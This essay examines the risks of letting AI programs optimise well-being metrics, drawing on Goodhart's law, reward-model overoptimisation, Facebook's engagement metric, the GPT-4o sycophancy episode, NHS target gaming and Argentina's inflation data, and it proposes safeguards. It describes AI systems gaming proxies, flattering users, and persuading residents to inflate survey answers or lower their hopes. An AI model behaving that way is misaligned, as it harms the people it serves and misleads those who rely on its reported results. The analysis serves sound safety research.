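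We don't know how common heavy-tailed errors are in well-being forecasts. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, programs that predict how people would rate a chatbot's answers, and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. Their reassuring results require errors to be independent of quality, but they say this is probably not true in practice, and that later reward models could have heavier tails. A city could check the distribution of its past forecasting errors, but it would need a very long record to see the rare ones.

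### What happens to the things left out

The errors so far were accidents of data. A measure can also omit part of a good life altogether. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove what happens to the missing part under five assumptions:

1. People value several things, and more of any of them is always better.
2. Resources are limited, so that at the limit, more of one thing means less of another.
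3. Each thing has a minimum below which it cannot fall.
4. The proxy counts some of the things but not all, and it rises with each one it counts.
5. The system continues until the proxy is as high as it can go.

If the process settles down, everything the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If an omitted thing were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it a little and use the freed resources for something the proxy measures. That would raise the score, so the system could not yet have reached the highest score.

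Suppose a city has twelve units of effort to divide among health, money, relationships and meaning. True flourishing is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts, so each extra unit in a domain does less good than the one before. The program's proxy is the sum of the square roots for health and money only.

| Health | Money | Relationships | Meaning | Proxy | True flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
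| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.00 | 6.47 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 6.93 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4.47 | 6.47 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The city had neglected health and money, so moving effort towards them at first raises both the score and residents' flourishing. After the second row, the score keeps rising but flourishing falls. By the third row, residents are back where they started, although the score has more than doubled. The last step adds 0.43 to the score but reduces flourishing by 1.57, because it takes away the last unit of friendship and the last unit of meaning, which are the most valuable. Officials who looked only at the score would see improvement in every row. A pilot covering the move from the first row to the second would succeed and give them confidence to continue.

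A second theorem gives two conditions under which the outcome can become arbitrarily bad: trade-offs that are worthwhile at first must eventually stop being so, and at least one omitted thing must be able to fall far enough. In the example nothing falls below zero, so flourishing cannot fall below 4.90 on this path. But real relationships can be worse than none, as in an abusive marriage, so zero is not always the worst outcome.

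Two of the assumptions are debatable for a city. The first is that good things compete, which isn't always true. Treating someone's depression may also bring back her friends, in which case a program that counted only health would improve relationships too. The theorem applies once such opportunities run out and the program has to take from one domain to give to another, which is the normal situation with a fixed budget. The second assumption, that the system goes all the way to the maximum, is more questionable. A program allowed to shift only 2% of the budget each year could stay near the second row for a long time, provided somebody stops it there.

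A measure can also go wrong by counting too much. VanderWeele's index, for example, includes money, which may be only a means to a good life. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a simple case in which a system can wait at an intermediate stage or move on to the real goal. Reaching the goal brings a large reward, but the system must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy gives one twentieth of that reward for each period spent at the intermediate stage, a system that maximises its average score never moves on. An AI financial adviser built this way might encourage a widow to keep her savings high every year and never spend them on moving closer to her grandchildren. The case is constructed to produce this result, but it shows that a small mistake about what counts can have a large effect on what a system does over time.

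Imperfect measures don't necessarily lead to disaster. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that any error in specifying human values, however small, leaves room for some proxy that is catastrophic to maximise. But the proxy in the proof is artificial, and according to the paper, most natural proxies will probably be well aligned if they have to meet a strict standard of closeness. A council therefore can't treat passing a closeness test as a guarantee of safety, but the theorem doesn't show how likely harm is.

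### Reward models and stronger systems

Researchers first saw these effects in small experiments. Kwa and colleagues recall a 2016 program that its developers trained to play a racing game for points, and that earned a high score without completing the course. Later studies used reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training because asking people to rate every answer would take too long. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared the reward model's score with a separate "gold" score that stood for the true aim. According to Kwa and colleagues, it found that performance on the true aim starts to fall once training moves the chatbot too far from its original behaviour. One reason may be that informative answers tend to be long, so the reward model learns to favour length and the chatbot produces longer answers that are no better.

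It is still unclear whether stronger models narrow or widen the gap between a proxy and its goal. A better model can forecast residents' life satisfaction more accurately, which reduces one source of error. It can also search more options and find mistakes in the measure that a weaker model would miss. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warned that its results might not extend to models capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, which the models of 2022 were not. The theoretical papers of 2025 and 2026 do not answer the question, because their conclusions depend on the shape of the errors or the closeness of the proxy, not on the system's capability. Settling it would require training weaker and stronger systems on the same flawed measure and comparing what happened to people. Until then, a council that switches to a more capable program should not assume that a measure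 that worked before will still work.

### Outrage and Facebook's metric

Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric is a well-known case of a company optimising a proxy for well-being. The company had asked users which interactions they found meaningful, and Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the News Feed would prioritise posts that spark conversations. According to KVIA, an American television station, internal documents later showed that the score depended partly on the relationship between the people involved. Likes, comments and replies to event invitations also earned different numbers of points, so an angry comment could raise the score just as a kind one could.

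Staff warned that the change was having the opposite of its intended effect and making the platform "an angrier place", according to the *Wall Street Journal*'s report on the documents, quoted in Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021). Company researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism because these drew the comments and reactions that the ranking rewarded. In an email quoted in the documents, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed pointed to a provocative post about race that had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, while pieces on self-care and animals had trouble reaching readers.

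Several forms of Goodhart's law probably combined here. Comments may have been a sign of meaningful contact while most people were chatting to friends, but the ranking then selected posts with unusually many comments, which arguments produce. Publishers who wanted readers supplied more arguments. The residents of a city are unlikely to respond as quickly as professional publishers, but the charities and companies that compete for its money might.

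Facebook disputed the conclusion. According to News Media Alliance, a lobby group for publishers, a spokesman replied that ranking changes are not to blame for the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades before such platforms existed. That is a fair point about political division in general, but a weaker answer to the finding about publishers, who had changed their posts in response to this ranking. The metric was a proxy for users' well-being, and its effect on their well-being remains unknown. But according to KVIA, an internal note from 2019 recorded that it had quickly helped Facebook with its older target, engagement, which had been a problem.

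### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

User ratings look like a more direct measure of whether a system helps people. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, a chatbot that about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

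OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). Each change had looked beneficial on its own. This was OpenAI's early assessment of its own product, and the company doesn't say how much of the problem came from the ratings.

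Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of them tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was very unlikely to reveal the fault, because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that had helped cause it. A council that trained an advice chatbot on residents' ratings and then used residents' ratings to check it would make the same mistake. It would need a measure that doesn't depend on how pleasant the conversation was, such as whether residents' rent arrears had fallen.

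In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it was exploring broader, "democratic feedback" on the chatbot's default behaviour. Hundreds of millions of people could already approve individual answers with a button, and collecting more of that approval would add to the problem. Democratic feedback could help if OpenAI used it to ask people how they want a chatbot to treat them over months.

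### A three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots

The GPT-4o episode shows that ratings can reward flattery, but it doesn't show how flattery affects people. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,364 American adults in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, the trial that Ruan and colleagues cite. They randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it over three weeks, on subjects such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o, with different instructions.

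After each conversation, people with the sycophantic chatbot reported feeling better and more understood than those with the neutral one, and they rated the conversation as more helpful. But over the three weeks they reported less satisfaction with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a 7-point scale compared with 5.70. A program that maximised ratings after each conversation would select the sycophantic chatbot, even though it left people less satisfied with their social lives.

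The researchers also let 500 other people try all three styles without labels and choose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it mostly said it understood them best, and were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting residents choose their own chatbot would therefore not solve the problem.

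The harm was small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the researchers had listed social satisfaction in advance only as an exploratory outcome. They found no difference in general mood, in the time people spent with others or in how well people felt understood by other humans. They had also chosen topics on which uncritical agreement could do damage, so the average conversation with a chatbot may be less harmful. Three weeks is too short to show whether the effect grows or fades. Still, the experiment is good evidence that people's ratings at the end of a conversation and their ratings of their social lives can move in opposite directions.

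### Changing the answers and not the lives

The trial also bears on the danger that a system judged by people's answers will influence those answers by talking to them. Participants with the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with others as before but rated their social interactions lower, so Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that their perception changed, not their behaviour. The statistical analysis suggests that this happened because the chatbot made people feel almost as well understood as their friends did, which made their friends seem less impressive by comparison. Here the influence lowered reported satisfaction, but nothing about the mechanism prevents a system from raising it.

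Manheim and Garrabrant call the general case metric manipulation, in which someone changes the metric directly without affecting the goal. For example, holding a thermometer over a candle raises the reading without warming the room. Similarly, a chatbot could get people to give higher answers on a life-satisfaction survey even though their lives haven't changed. It could remind residents of their blessings the evening before the survey, compare them with people who are worse off, or persuade them to expect less.

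Raising survey answers can be extremely cheap. Suppose a series of cheerful messages costs £2 per person and raises answers by 0.1 points. If analysts assume the effect lasts all year, the messages are worth £1,300 per person at the Treasury's value of £13,000 per point, or 650 times their cost. The weekly home visits described earlier are worth one and a half times their cost. A program that allocates the budget by this measure will pay for messages to everyone before it pays for a single visit.

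If the program tries different messages and keeps those that precede higher answers, it will also keep messages that only affect how people fill in the form, even without any intention to deceive. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show a related effect in a very simple simulation, in which an algorithm's recommendations change a user's preferences and further optimisation then harms the true goal. They point out that testing an algorithm on a fixed set of past data can't reveal this, because the algorithm had not yet influenced the people in the data.

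It can be hard to say which changes count as manipulation. A woman who learns in therapy to stop comparing herself with her neighbours may rate her life higher and be better off. Mrs Clarke's rating may also rise, from 8 to 9, if a chatbot persuades her that going outdoors is overrated, and persuading her costs much less than finding her a ground-floor flat. Governments have always been rather bad at lowering people's hopes, the tactic Frey and Stutzer feared, because they address everyone at once. A chatbot can find out what a particular resident hopes for and argue with her about it every day.

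The danger is much smaller when the system has no contact with respondents. A program that schedules hospital appointments could inflate a survey result only indirectly, such as by moving appointments away from survey week. A council therefore has a strong reason not to judge a conversational system by what its users say about their lives, unless it also has other evidence, which the system can't change by persuading users.

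### Compared with what?

Advocates of flourishing metrics can accept all of this and reply that governments and companies already optimise worse proxies. Ruan and colleagues observe that economies have pursued GDP, productivity and shareholder value for over a century, although these capture only part of human welfare. If AI amplifies whatever objective people give it, a flawed measure of flourishing may still be a better objective than revenue.

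Some evidence from industry supports this. From 2012 to 2016, YouTube tried to reach a billion hours of viewing a day, but it also suppressed clickbait, which reduced viewing at first. According to Partnership on AI, citing a book by the investor John Doerr, viewing recovered within months because people looked for more satisfying videos. YouTube later added measures of user satisfaction and social responsibility to its objective. It has not said what they measure, so the case shows that a broader target can be commercially viable, but not that it improved anybody's life.

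Suppose that, in the twelve-unit example, a program maximises a proxy that counts only some of the four domains, and the program divides the units equally among the domains counted.

| Domains the proxy counts | Final flourishing |
|---|---|
| One | 3.46 |
| Two | 4.90 |
| Three | 6.00 |
| All four | 6.93 |

In this example, a broader proxy is always better than a narrower one, which supports the advocates' case. A city whose software already maximises money alone would gain a great deal by adding health to the measure, and more by adding relationships. But the city's flourishing was 6.47 before any optimisation, and completely maximising even the proxy that counts three of the four domains leaves residents worse off than they were then.

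The reply is therefore convincing when a machine already optimises hard for a narrow target, as with a news feed built for engagement. It is less convincing for a council whose budget comes out of committee meetings, old commitments and residents' complaints. That budget is only loosely aimed at GDP or efficiency, and the complaints may protect things that no indicator covers. Replacing this process with software that optimises much harder for a better measure could still make people's lives worse.

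Ruan and colleagues also suggest using flourishing figures as an early warning that AI systems are harming people, before the damage becomes obvious. A city could use them to monitor a program that optimises something simpler, such as waiting times. The warning would be most useful if the program could raise the flourishing figures only by improving residents' lives and was not rewarded for raising them.

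## How officials and citizens distort the measure

People can raise a flourishing score without improving anyone's life, just as a program can. Officials run the survey and residents answer it, and both may want a particular result once decisions depend on the score.

### How a happiness index loses its accuracy

Frey objects to maximising happiness partly because it leaves citizens without a say, and also thinks it would spoil the data. In *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, Frey and Gallus (2013) grant that life-satisfaction surveys work well when no decisions depend on the results, because respondents have little reason to lie and chance influences such as the weather cancel out over thousands of answers.

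When a government announces that raising average reported happiness is its main goal, most voters judge it by the published figure, because they have little direct experience of how the whole country is doing. The media report every change in the figure. A government that fears losing the next election can try to raise it by reducing unemployment, which would make people happier, but that may take years, while changing the survey takes weeks. Respondents can also distort the figure, because they know that a low answer hurts the government and a high one helps it. Under a right-wing government, a left-wing voter can report being less happy than she is and a right-wing voter can report being happier, and nobody can check. Frey and Gallus conclude that the index "can no longer be trusted", even if it was accurate before.

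Their companion paper, *Political economy of happiness* (Frey and Gallus, 2013), describes many ways to raise the index without making anyone happier. The table lists the main ones, with something an outsider could check for each.

| What the government changes | How it raises the index | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Question order | Asks about politics after life satisfaction, not before | Old and new questionnaires |
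| Timing | Runs the survey in spring or on Valentine's Day | Interview dates |
| Population | Leaves out prisoners or immigrants and includes visitors | The definition of who counts |
| Reminders | Chases only the people likely to be content | Response rates by neighbourhood |
| Outliers | Discards very low answers as insincere | The number of discarded answers |
| Answers | Deletes unhappy answers or invents happy ones | A separate survey |
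| The index itself | Adopts a more favourable measure | The old measure, if someone still calculates it |

A composite index lets officials distort the measure through their choice of weights, which they can't do with a simple average of answers to one question. If health rises by 0.2 points and relationships fall by 0.2, an index with equal weights stays the same, but one that gives health a weight of 0.6 and relationships 0.4 rises by 0.04. An official who sees the results before setting the weights can nearly always find defensible weights that show progress.

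### How far officials could move the figure

The order of survey questions can substantially change reported well-being. Early in 2009, Gallup asked a random half of the people in its daily American survey about politics before asking them to place their lives on Cantril's ladder. Their average answer was about 0.6 steps lower than the other half's. That is twice the gain assumed earlier for weekly home visits, and it applied to everyone who got the political questions. Gallup later put a question about people's personal lives in between, which removed most of the effect. A ministry that asks about politics first could report a large one-time rise in well-being by moving those questions to the end, and call the change a technical improvement.

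Officials can also raise a city's average more by leaving people out of the survey than by helping them. Suppose a city of 100,000 has 1,000 isolated residents who rate their lives 4 on average, while everyone else averages 7. The city's average is 6.97. Visits that raise the isolated residents' ratings by 0.3 points would add 0.003 to the city's average. Dropping those residents from the survey would add 0.03, ten times as much, and cost nothing.

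The Valentine's Day trick looks less promising. In the same American survey, people's moods improved slightly on that day but much more around Christmas, and a government that already surveys at the best time of year can gain nothing more from timing.

Frey and Gallus show that manipulation would be easy and tempting, but not how often it would happen. They acknowledge that there is little research on its extent, yet suggest that manipulating economic statistics is the rule rather than the exception. Their examples include governments that moved public debt off their books or left the long-term unemployed out of the unemployment rate. These examples can't show that manipulation is the rule, because they include only statistics that were manipulated. Frey and Gallus also assume that voters care mainly about one number, so their argument applies much less to Britain's dashboard of 59 measures,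 where no minister's job depends on any single measure.

### Whether a respondent has a reason to lie

One respondent has almost no influence on a national figure. In a survey of 10,000 people, a man who answers 0 when he means 7 lowers the average by 0.0007 points. As Frey (2012) argues in *Happiness And Public Policies*, lying does him no harm, except perhaps to his conscience, but it doesn't benefit him either. If he lies, he is probably expressing disapproval, much as people vote although a single vote almost never decides an election.

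Such gestures could still shift the average. If 15% of respondents understate their satisfaction by 2 points and 10% overstate it by 2, the average falls by 0.1 points, which is more than most policies could realistically raise it. Nobody knows whether this many people would do so, and Frey and Gallus offer no survey evidence that anyone has.

Politics can affect survey answers even when nobody is trying to deceive. Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, found that Americans rated their own lives lower just after answering a question about the country's direction, but only if they disapproved of it. This makes partisan bias in a happiness index more plausible and suggests that such surveys were never quite as neutral as Frey and Gallus initially grant.

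The incentive to lie is much stronger in smaller groups. In a care home with 20 residents, changing one answer from 7 to 0 lowers the average by 0.35 points. If the city distributed its vacant flat by life satisfaction, Ms Brown, who wants it most, would have a strong incentive to rate her life 0. Dishonest answers are therefore a greater concern for a program that allocates help by local or individual ratings than for the national index that Frey and Gallus have in mind.

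### English hospitals and ambulances

No country has yet tied careers and budgets to a happiness index in the way discussed here, but England tied them to health-care targets. From 2001, the Department of Health published a yearly rating of up to three stars for each organisation in the National Health Service (NHS). The rating covered about 50 kinds of target, but a few key ones counted most. Managers with poor ratings faced public embarrassment and a greater risk of dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls the system "targets and terror" and compares it with Soviet production planning.

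Reported performance improved dramatically.

| Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients leave the emergency department within four hours | 23% stayed longer (2002) | 5.3% stayed longer (spring 2004) |
| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes | Some services managed only 40% (1999–2000) | The worst managed nearly 70% (2002–03) |
| Nobody waits over 12 months for planned hospital treatment | Tens of thousands waited longer (late 1990s) | Almost nobody did (March 2003) |

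The other countries of the United Kingdom had no star ratings. In March 2003, the share of their patients waiting more than 12 months for planned treatment ranged from 10% in Scotland to 22% in Northern Ireland. The ambulance target had existed since 1996, but performance jumped only once the target counted towards star ratings.

The ambulance data also contained signs of cheating. If crews record their times honestly, the number of calls should tail off fairly smoothly from one minute to the next. In some services it jumped at eight minutes and then dropped, which strongly suggests that staff had recorded times between eight and nine minutes as less than eight. Inspectors found evidence of such "corrections" in a third of ambulance services. The share of emergency calls that services classed as life-threatening also ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

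Hospitals found other ways to meet their targets. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff could be sure of seeing them within four hours. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The target harmed the service it was meant to improve, which is the damage Campbell warned of.

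Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was real, because nobody systematically audited the figures. Patient surveys offer a rough check. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients left within four hours, but only 77% of patients said they had, up from 69% two years earlier. Patients' reports therefore improved too, but by less than the official figures suggest. Various studies found gaming in between 7% and 33% of the organisations they examined.

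Cheating on a life satisfaction target would be harder to detect. Patients' accounts could contradict hospitals' recorded waiting times, but the official figure for life satisfaction already comes from asking people. If a council promised to reduce the number of residents who answer 4 or below, officials might change some 4s to 5s. The extra 5s would stand out less than a spike in waiting times because whole-number answers don't follow a smooth curve.

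### Argentina's inflation rate

Argentina's national government altered the country's official inflation figure. Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia (2016), in *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics*, report that in 2006, when inflation was around 10%, the government pressed INDEC, the national statistics office, to give less weight to items whose prices were rising fastest. It also wanted INDEC to use prices from official price-control lists even if the surveyed shops did not stock the goods. In February 2007 the government dismissed senior INDEC staff, including Graciela Bevacqua, who led the team that calculated the consumer price index. The official monthly inflation rate fell from 1.1% in January to 0.4% in February.

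Within weeks, INDEC employees told the public what had happened. Outsiders began to publish their own estimates of inflation. Cavallo (2013), in *Online and official price indexes*, compared official inflation with prices on supermarket websites in five Latin American countries. The two matched well in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but not in Argentina. In 2011 the government fined private consultants who refused to reveal their methods, and later threatened them with prosecution. A judge overturned the fines, but the manipulation continued until a new government took office in December 2015, almost nine years after the employees exposed it.

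The government gained little. It paid less on bonds linked to inflation, but its own pension funds held most of them, and it had to pay much higher interest on new debt. It also fooled few households, whose expectations soon followed the unofficial estimates. In an experiment in December 2012, Cavallo and colleagues gave people different inflation figures and told them whether the source was official. People who heard that official inflation was 10% reacted much like those who heard that unofficial inflation was 20%. They had evidently learned that the official rate was about 10 points too low and corrected for it.

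Frey and Gallus expect governments to manipulate a happiness index even more readily, because it rests on subjective answers. Residents can't observe their city's average life satisfaction the way shoppers in Buenos Aires could see prices rising. An independent survey could expose a false figure, as the supermarket prices did, if the government allowed it.

### When people adopt the metric as their own aim

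A metric can also change people who have no wish to cheat. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes how people whose values are rich, subtle or still developing can come to base their decisions mainly on a simplified version of those values, often a number, without adapting it to their own circumstances. In one of his examples, a couple on holiday in Europe skipped the opera and cancelled dinners with a friend because they had not met the daily step goals on their fitness trackers.

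Someone who counts her steps for a few months, asks whether she feels healthier and drops the step goal if she doesn't is using the number as a guide and still pursuing health. Nguyen's main evidence that people lose this control over how they use a number comes from research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on American law schools. Before a magazine began to rank the schools, applicants often had to think about what they wanted from a legal education, because some schools specialised in corporate law and others in social activism. Once the rankings appeared, most applicants seemed to care directly about a school's position. The schools changed too, but mainly in response to an ordinary incentive, since a lower rank meant fewer donations and applicants.

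Nguyen thinks people flourish when they adjust their aims in response to how their lives are going. When he took up rock climbing, he was miserable trying to master ever harder routes, and became happy once he looked for elegant ones instead. An institution can't let a metric vary from person to person like this, because it has to count everyone the same way.

Suppose a city gives residents an app that scores their relationships by counting social contacts. A widower who used to play one long game of chess a week with an old friend now goes to four coffee mornings instead, because they score higher. His score rises, and his records are accurate, so an auditor would find nothing wrong, but he has lost the friendship he valued. If he comes to believe that friendship means frequent contact, he may say in a survey that his relationships have improved.

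The staff are vulnerable to a subtler version, which Nguyen calls application capture. A home visitor may still sincerely say her job is to help people live well, but judge each visit by whether it improved the score.

Nguyen does not claim that value capture is always bad, and a simple target can help people do what they already want, such as exercise. No study he discusses concerns a flourishing index, so the size of the effect is unknown. It is probably smaller for a life-satisfaction question, which people answer by their own standards and which gives them little to imitate, than for a count of contacts, which makes it clear what to do to raise the score. Choosing the metric democratically would help it suit the city, but each resident would still receive a standard that other people chose.

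### When a program acts on the figure

None of these cases involved an AI system, but they suggest a risk in letting a program act on an official figure automatically. People had to believe Argentina's false inflation rate for it to influence them, and they corrected for it instead. A program that calculates payments from an official figure would use it as published unless its builders included a correction.

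Allocating money by survey results gives many more officials a reason to tamper with the data. Suppose a program divides £10 million among ten districts in proportion to the estimated number of residents who rate their lives 4 or below. Each district has 1,000 such residents, so each gets £1 million. If the survey reaches one resident in ten, a manager who changes 20 answers from 5 to 4 adds 200 people to her district's estimate. Its share rises to 1,200 out of 10,200, or about £1.18 million, a gain of almost £9,000 per altered form. A minister seeking re-election has the opposite incentive, to make the figures look good, but there is no reason to expect the two distortions to cancel out.

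Automation would also mean that fewer people could notice manipulation. Members of a committee setting a budget may wonder why one district has suddenly become so unhappy, but a program can turn a survey file into payments without anyone reading it. Frey and Gallus add that computerised answers leave no paper record in which to trace changes. In England, some of the evidence of gaming came from inspectors who visited in person. Bevan and Hood also cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where a member of staff gave inspectors a useful tip during almost every inspection. An automated system gives staff fewer chances to speak up.

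Software could make some cheating easier to catch, because it can record every change and search all the data for patterns like the spike at eight minutes. But people who know what it looks for can avoid detection. Bevan and Hood illustrate this with Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. A statistical check on deaths, applied to old records, would have identified him in 1988. They think the check would probably have failed if he had known about it while practising, because he would have kept deaths below the threshold. A manager who knew that the software flagged districts with more than 20 suspicious answers could likewise stop at 20.

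## Limiting the harm from a wrong measure

Audits can catch some cheating, but even a measure that nobody has tampered with can contain large errors or omit part of a good life. A council that lets a program optimise such a measure can limit the damage by setting minimum levels, limiting how hard the program searches, having it treat its objective as uncertain, or comparing its results with measures it has no access to. All of these have drawbacks, and several work only if the council already suspects where its measure is weak.

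### Floors

A floor is a minimum level in one domain that must be met however much other domains gain. Ruan and colleagues' approval conditions include such thresholds. Floors address the failure in the twelve-unit example, where a program whose score counted only health and money took every unit away from relationships and meaning. Suppose the council now requires at least 2 units each for relationships and meaning. The program gives them exactly 2 each and divides the other 8 between health and money.

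| Rule | Health | Money | Relationships | Meaning | Score | Flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floors | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| Floor of 2 for relationships only | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| Floors of 2 for both | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4.00 | 6.83 |
| Floors of 5 for both | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.00 | 6.47 |
| Best possible division | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 6.93 |

Modest floors for relationships and meaning recover about 95% of the loss, even though the score still ignores both domains. The council doesn't have to get the level exactly right, since equal floors anywhere between 1 and 5 units leave residents at least as well off as they were before any optimisation, when flourishing was 6.47. But someone must know which domains need a floor, because with a floor for relationships alone, the program takes everything from meaning.

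Floors can also conflict: floors of 4 in all four domains would need 16 units, but the city has only 12, so the council would have to decide which floor to break. Officials whom the council judges by the score will also want lower floors. Cutting the floor for relationships from 2 units to 1 would raise the score by 0.24 and reduce flourishing by 0.17, but their reports would show only the rise in the score.

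*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) tests a similar rule on language models. Its method makes a chatbot's answers as helpful as possible while keeping their expected harmlessness above a threshold. To show how one might choose the threshold, the researchers had GPT-4 judge answers from a small model, and it judged over 90% of those scoring at least −12, on a scale from −36 to 0, to be harmless. On one safety dataset, the method met its threshold and beat the leading alternative, which combines the goals in a weighted sum, by 22.3% on helpfulness. GPT-4 also judged that comparison, which makes the result less independent.

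A threshold on expected harmlessness still allows individual answers to fall below it. Similarly, a city could meet a minimum average score for residents' relationships even if one resident saw nobody. The minimum should therefore apply to each person, or at least to each small group.

A floor also depends on the accuracy of the indicator used to check it. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, studied a robot arm whose control model proposes several short movements at a time. A simulator predicts how safe and useful each movement would be. They added errors, typically of 10 centimetres, to the predicted positions of objects. They then applied a strict floor, discarding every movement the simulator predicted would be unsafe and choosing the most useful of the rest.

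Over the same set of decisions, this rule allowed an unsafe movement 95 times when it chose from 5 candidates and 161 times when it chose from 75. The larger search found more movements that only looked safe. A council has the same problem if it checks its floor for relationships by counting social contacts, because a program that compares thousands of budgets will find the cheapest way to produce contacts.

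### Choosing a good option instead of the best

Other safeguards reduce optimisation pressure, so the council doesn't need to know which domain is at risk. The simplest is satisficing, which means accepting any option that scores well enough. In the twelve-unit example, the council could tell the program to accept any division with a score of at least 3.46. The best possible division qualifies, but so does one that gives 3 units each to health and money, 6 to relationships and none to meaning, with flourishing of only 5.91. Satisficing removes the reason to strip the omitted domains but doesn't protect them. A satisficing program may also pick the highest-scoring option, since that option meets the threshold too.

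Quantilisation deals with this second problem by having the program rank a set of ordinary options by score and pick one at random from the best 10%, say. Jessica Taylor proposed the method, and *New paper* (2015), a post by MIRI, an American institute that studies risks from advanced AI, summarises her work. She proved that the expected harm from choosing this way is at most 10 times that from choosing at random from all the ordinary options. For the best 1%, the limit is 100 times.

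In the earlier example, each of the 1,000 schemes has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a data mistake that adds 3 points to its forecast.

| The program picks | Chance of picking a scheme with a mistake | Expected true gain |
|---|---|---|
| Any scheme at random | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| At random from the best 10% | 1% | 0.12 |
| At random from the best 1% | 10% | 0.17 |
| The highest forecast | 63% | 0.10 |

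Here, choosing from the best 1% works best. That changes if the mistakes hide real harm, as when a survey loses contact with the residents of a closed hostel. If each mistaken scheme lowered life satisfaction by 2 points, choosing from the best 10% would still gain about 0.10 points on average, but choosing from the best 1% would lose 0.03, and choosing the highest forecast would lose more than a full point. The right fraction therefore depends on how bad the worst hidden error could be, which the council doesn't know. *Embedded Agency* makes this point and adds that results seem to improve as the fraction narrows, until they fail, possibly suddenly.

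The method also needs a trustworthy set of ordinary options. A council could use its officials' past budgets, but if those always left out isolated people, a budget chosen at random from them usually will too. Small risks also accumulate: a program with a 1% risk of picking a mistaken scheme each week has a 41% chance of picking at least one within a year. And if the data contain no serious mistakes, a council that chooses at random from the best 10% gives up nearly half of the 0.23 points that the option with the highest forecast would deliver. Residents may reasonably ask why their budget was chosen at random when another had a higher forecast.

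A gentler version gives every option some chance of selection but favours those with high scores. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, for a broad class of selection methods, the true result either moves in one direction as selection gets stricter or reverses exactly once. If it rises and then falls, one can look for the level of strictness at which it peaks. In one of their experiments, the score was misleading only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. Even so, when the choice was among 50 or more answers, gentler selection raised true quality by about 10% compared with picking the highest-scoring answer.

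To find the peak, Khalaf and colleagues' method requires a sample of options whose scores and true values are both known. Their true values came from the experiment's design or from a second, more trusted model. A city would have to get true values from trials or long interviews, but only once for each measure.

Khattar and colleagues tried softer selection on the robot arm, with 75 candidates per decision and three kinds of simulator error. The share of attempts that finished the task safely rose from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly, and only from 44.5% to 45.8% when the simulator had errors in object positions. Without any selection, the share was 43.8%. No single setting was best for every error, and the researchers call the benefit modest. A council would also not know which kind of error its measure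 has.

### Early stopping

In the twelve-unit example, optimisation helped residents at first and hurt them later, so the council could have done better by stopping the program in time. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this pattern in 30,400 tests on small simulated problems, such as crossing a grid. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. This figure depends on how the researchers made their proxies, so it doesn't estimate how often a council's measure would fail.

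Karwowski and colleagues explain the pattern geometrically. They treat the proxy and the true reward as two directions with an angle θ between them. At 0 degrees, both rank every way of behaving identically. At any angle below 90 degrees, a program that moves straight in the proxy's direction also improves the true reward. Eventually it reaches a limit on what is possible, such as a fixed budget, and can raise the proxy only by moving along that limit, which may take it away from the true goal. The proxy also rises more slowly after each such turn, and the researchers use this as a warning. Their rule is to stop when

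increase in proxy ÷ change in behaviour < *S* × sin θ

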